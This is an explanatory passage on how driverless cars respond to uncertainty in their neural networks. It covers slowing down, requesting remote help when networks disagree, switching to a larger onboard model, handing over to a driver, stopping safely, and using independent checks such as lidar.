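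Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, built this response into a real driverless race car. A network sorts the track ahead into seven classes, from a hard left turn to a hard right, and the controller lowers the requested speed when the network's entropy is high. They tested the network on 268 images of fallen cones, randomly placed cones and confusing junctions, none of them in the training data. Its entropy was clearly higher on these than on normal images. An ordinary network was less accurate and separated the two groups less well. The controller does not have to distinguish between the kinds of uncertainty, since slowing down is sensible for both.

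The distinction matters more when the car needs outside help. A remote assistant looks through the car's own cameras, so thick fog obscures the assistant's view too. When an unfamiliar object is in clear view, the assistant can supply knowledge that the network lacks, as with the empty bag in SAE International's example. Disagreement between networks is therefore a better reason to ask for help than shared doubt. The car should also have a safe default, as the wrong answer in Austin shows. Remote help is too slow when a pedestrian may step out within a second.

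A system can also respond to disagreement by switching to a larger onboard network. Kumar's team did this only when the epistemic score was high and the aleatoric score low, reasoning that extra computing cannot recover detail the camera never recorded. This cut computing by about 60% with almost no loss of accuracy.

Handing over to a driver can help with either kind of uncertainty, because a person in the seat has both general knowledge and a separate view of the road. The warning must come early enough for this to work. The car should stop only as a last resort, when both measures are high or when it is still uncertain after slowing down and requesting help. Stopping on a fast road is itself dangerous, so the car should start looking for a safe place while it can still choose one.

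None of these responses helps when all the networks are confidently wrong, because nothing triggers them. Protection then has to come from something that does not depend on the ensemble's uncertainty, such as a lidar check for solid objects or a low speed limit near schools.
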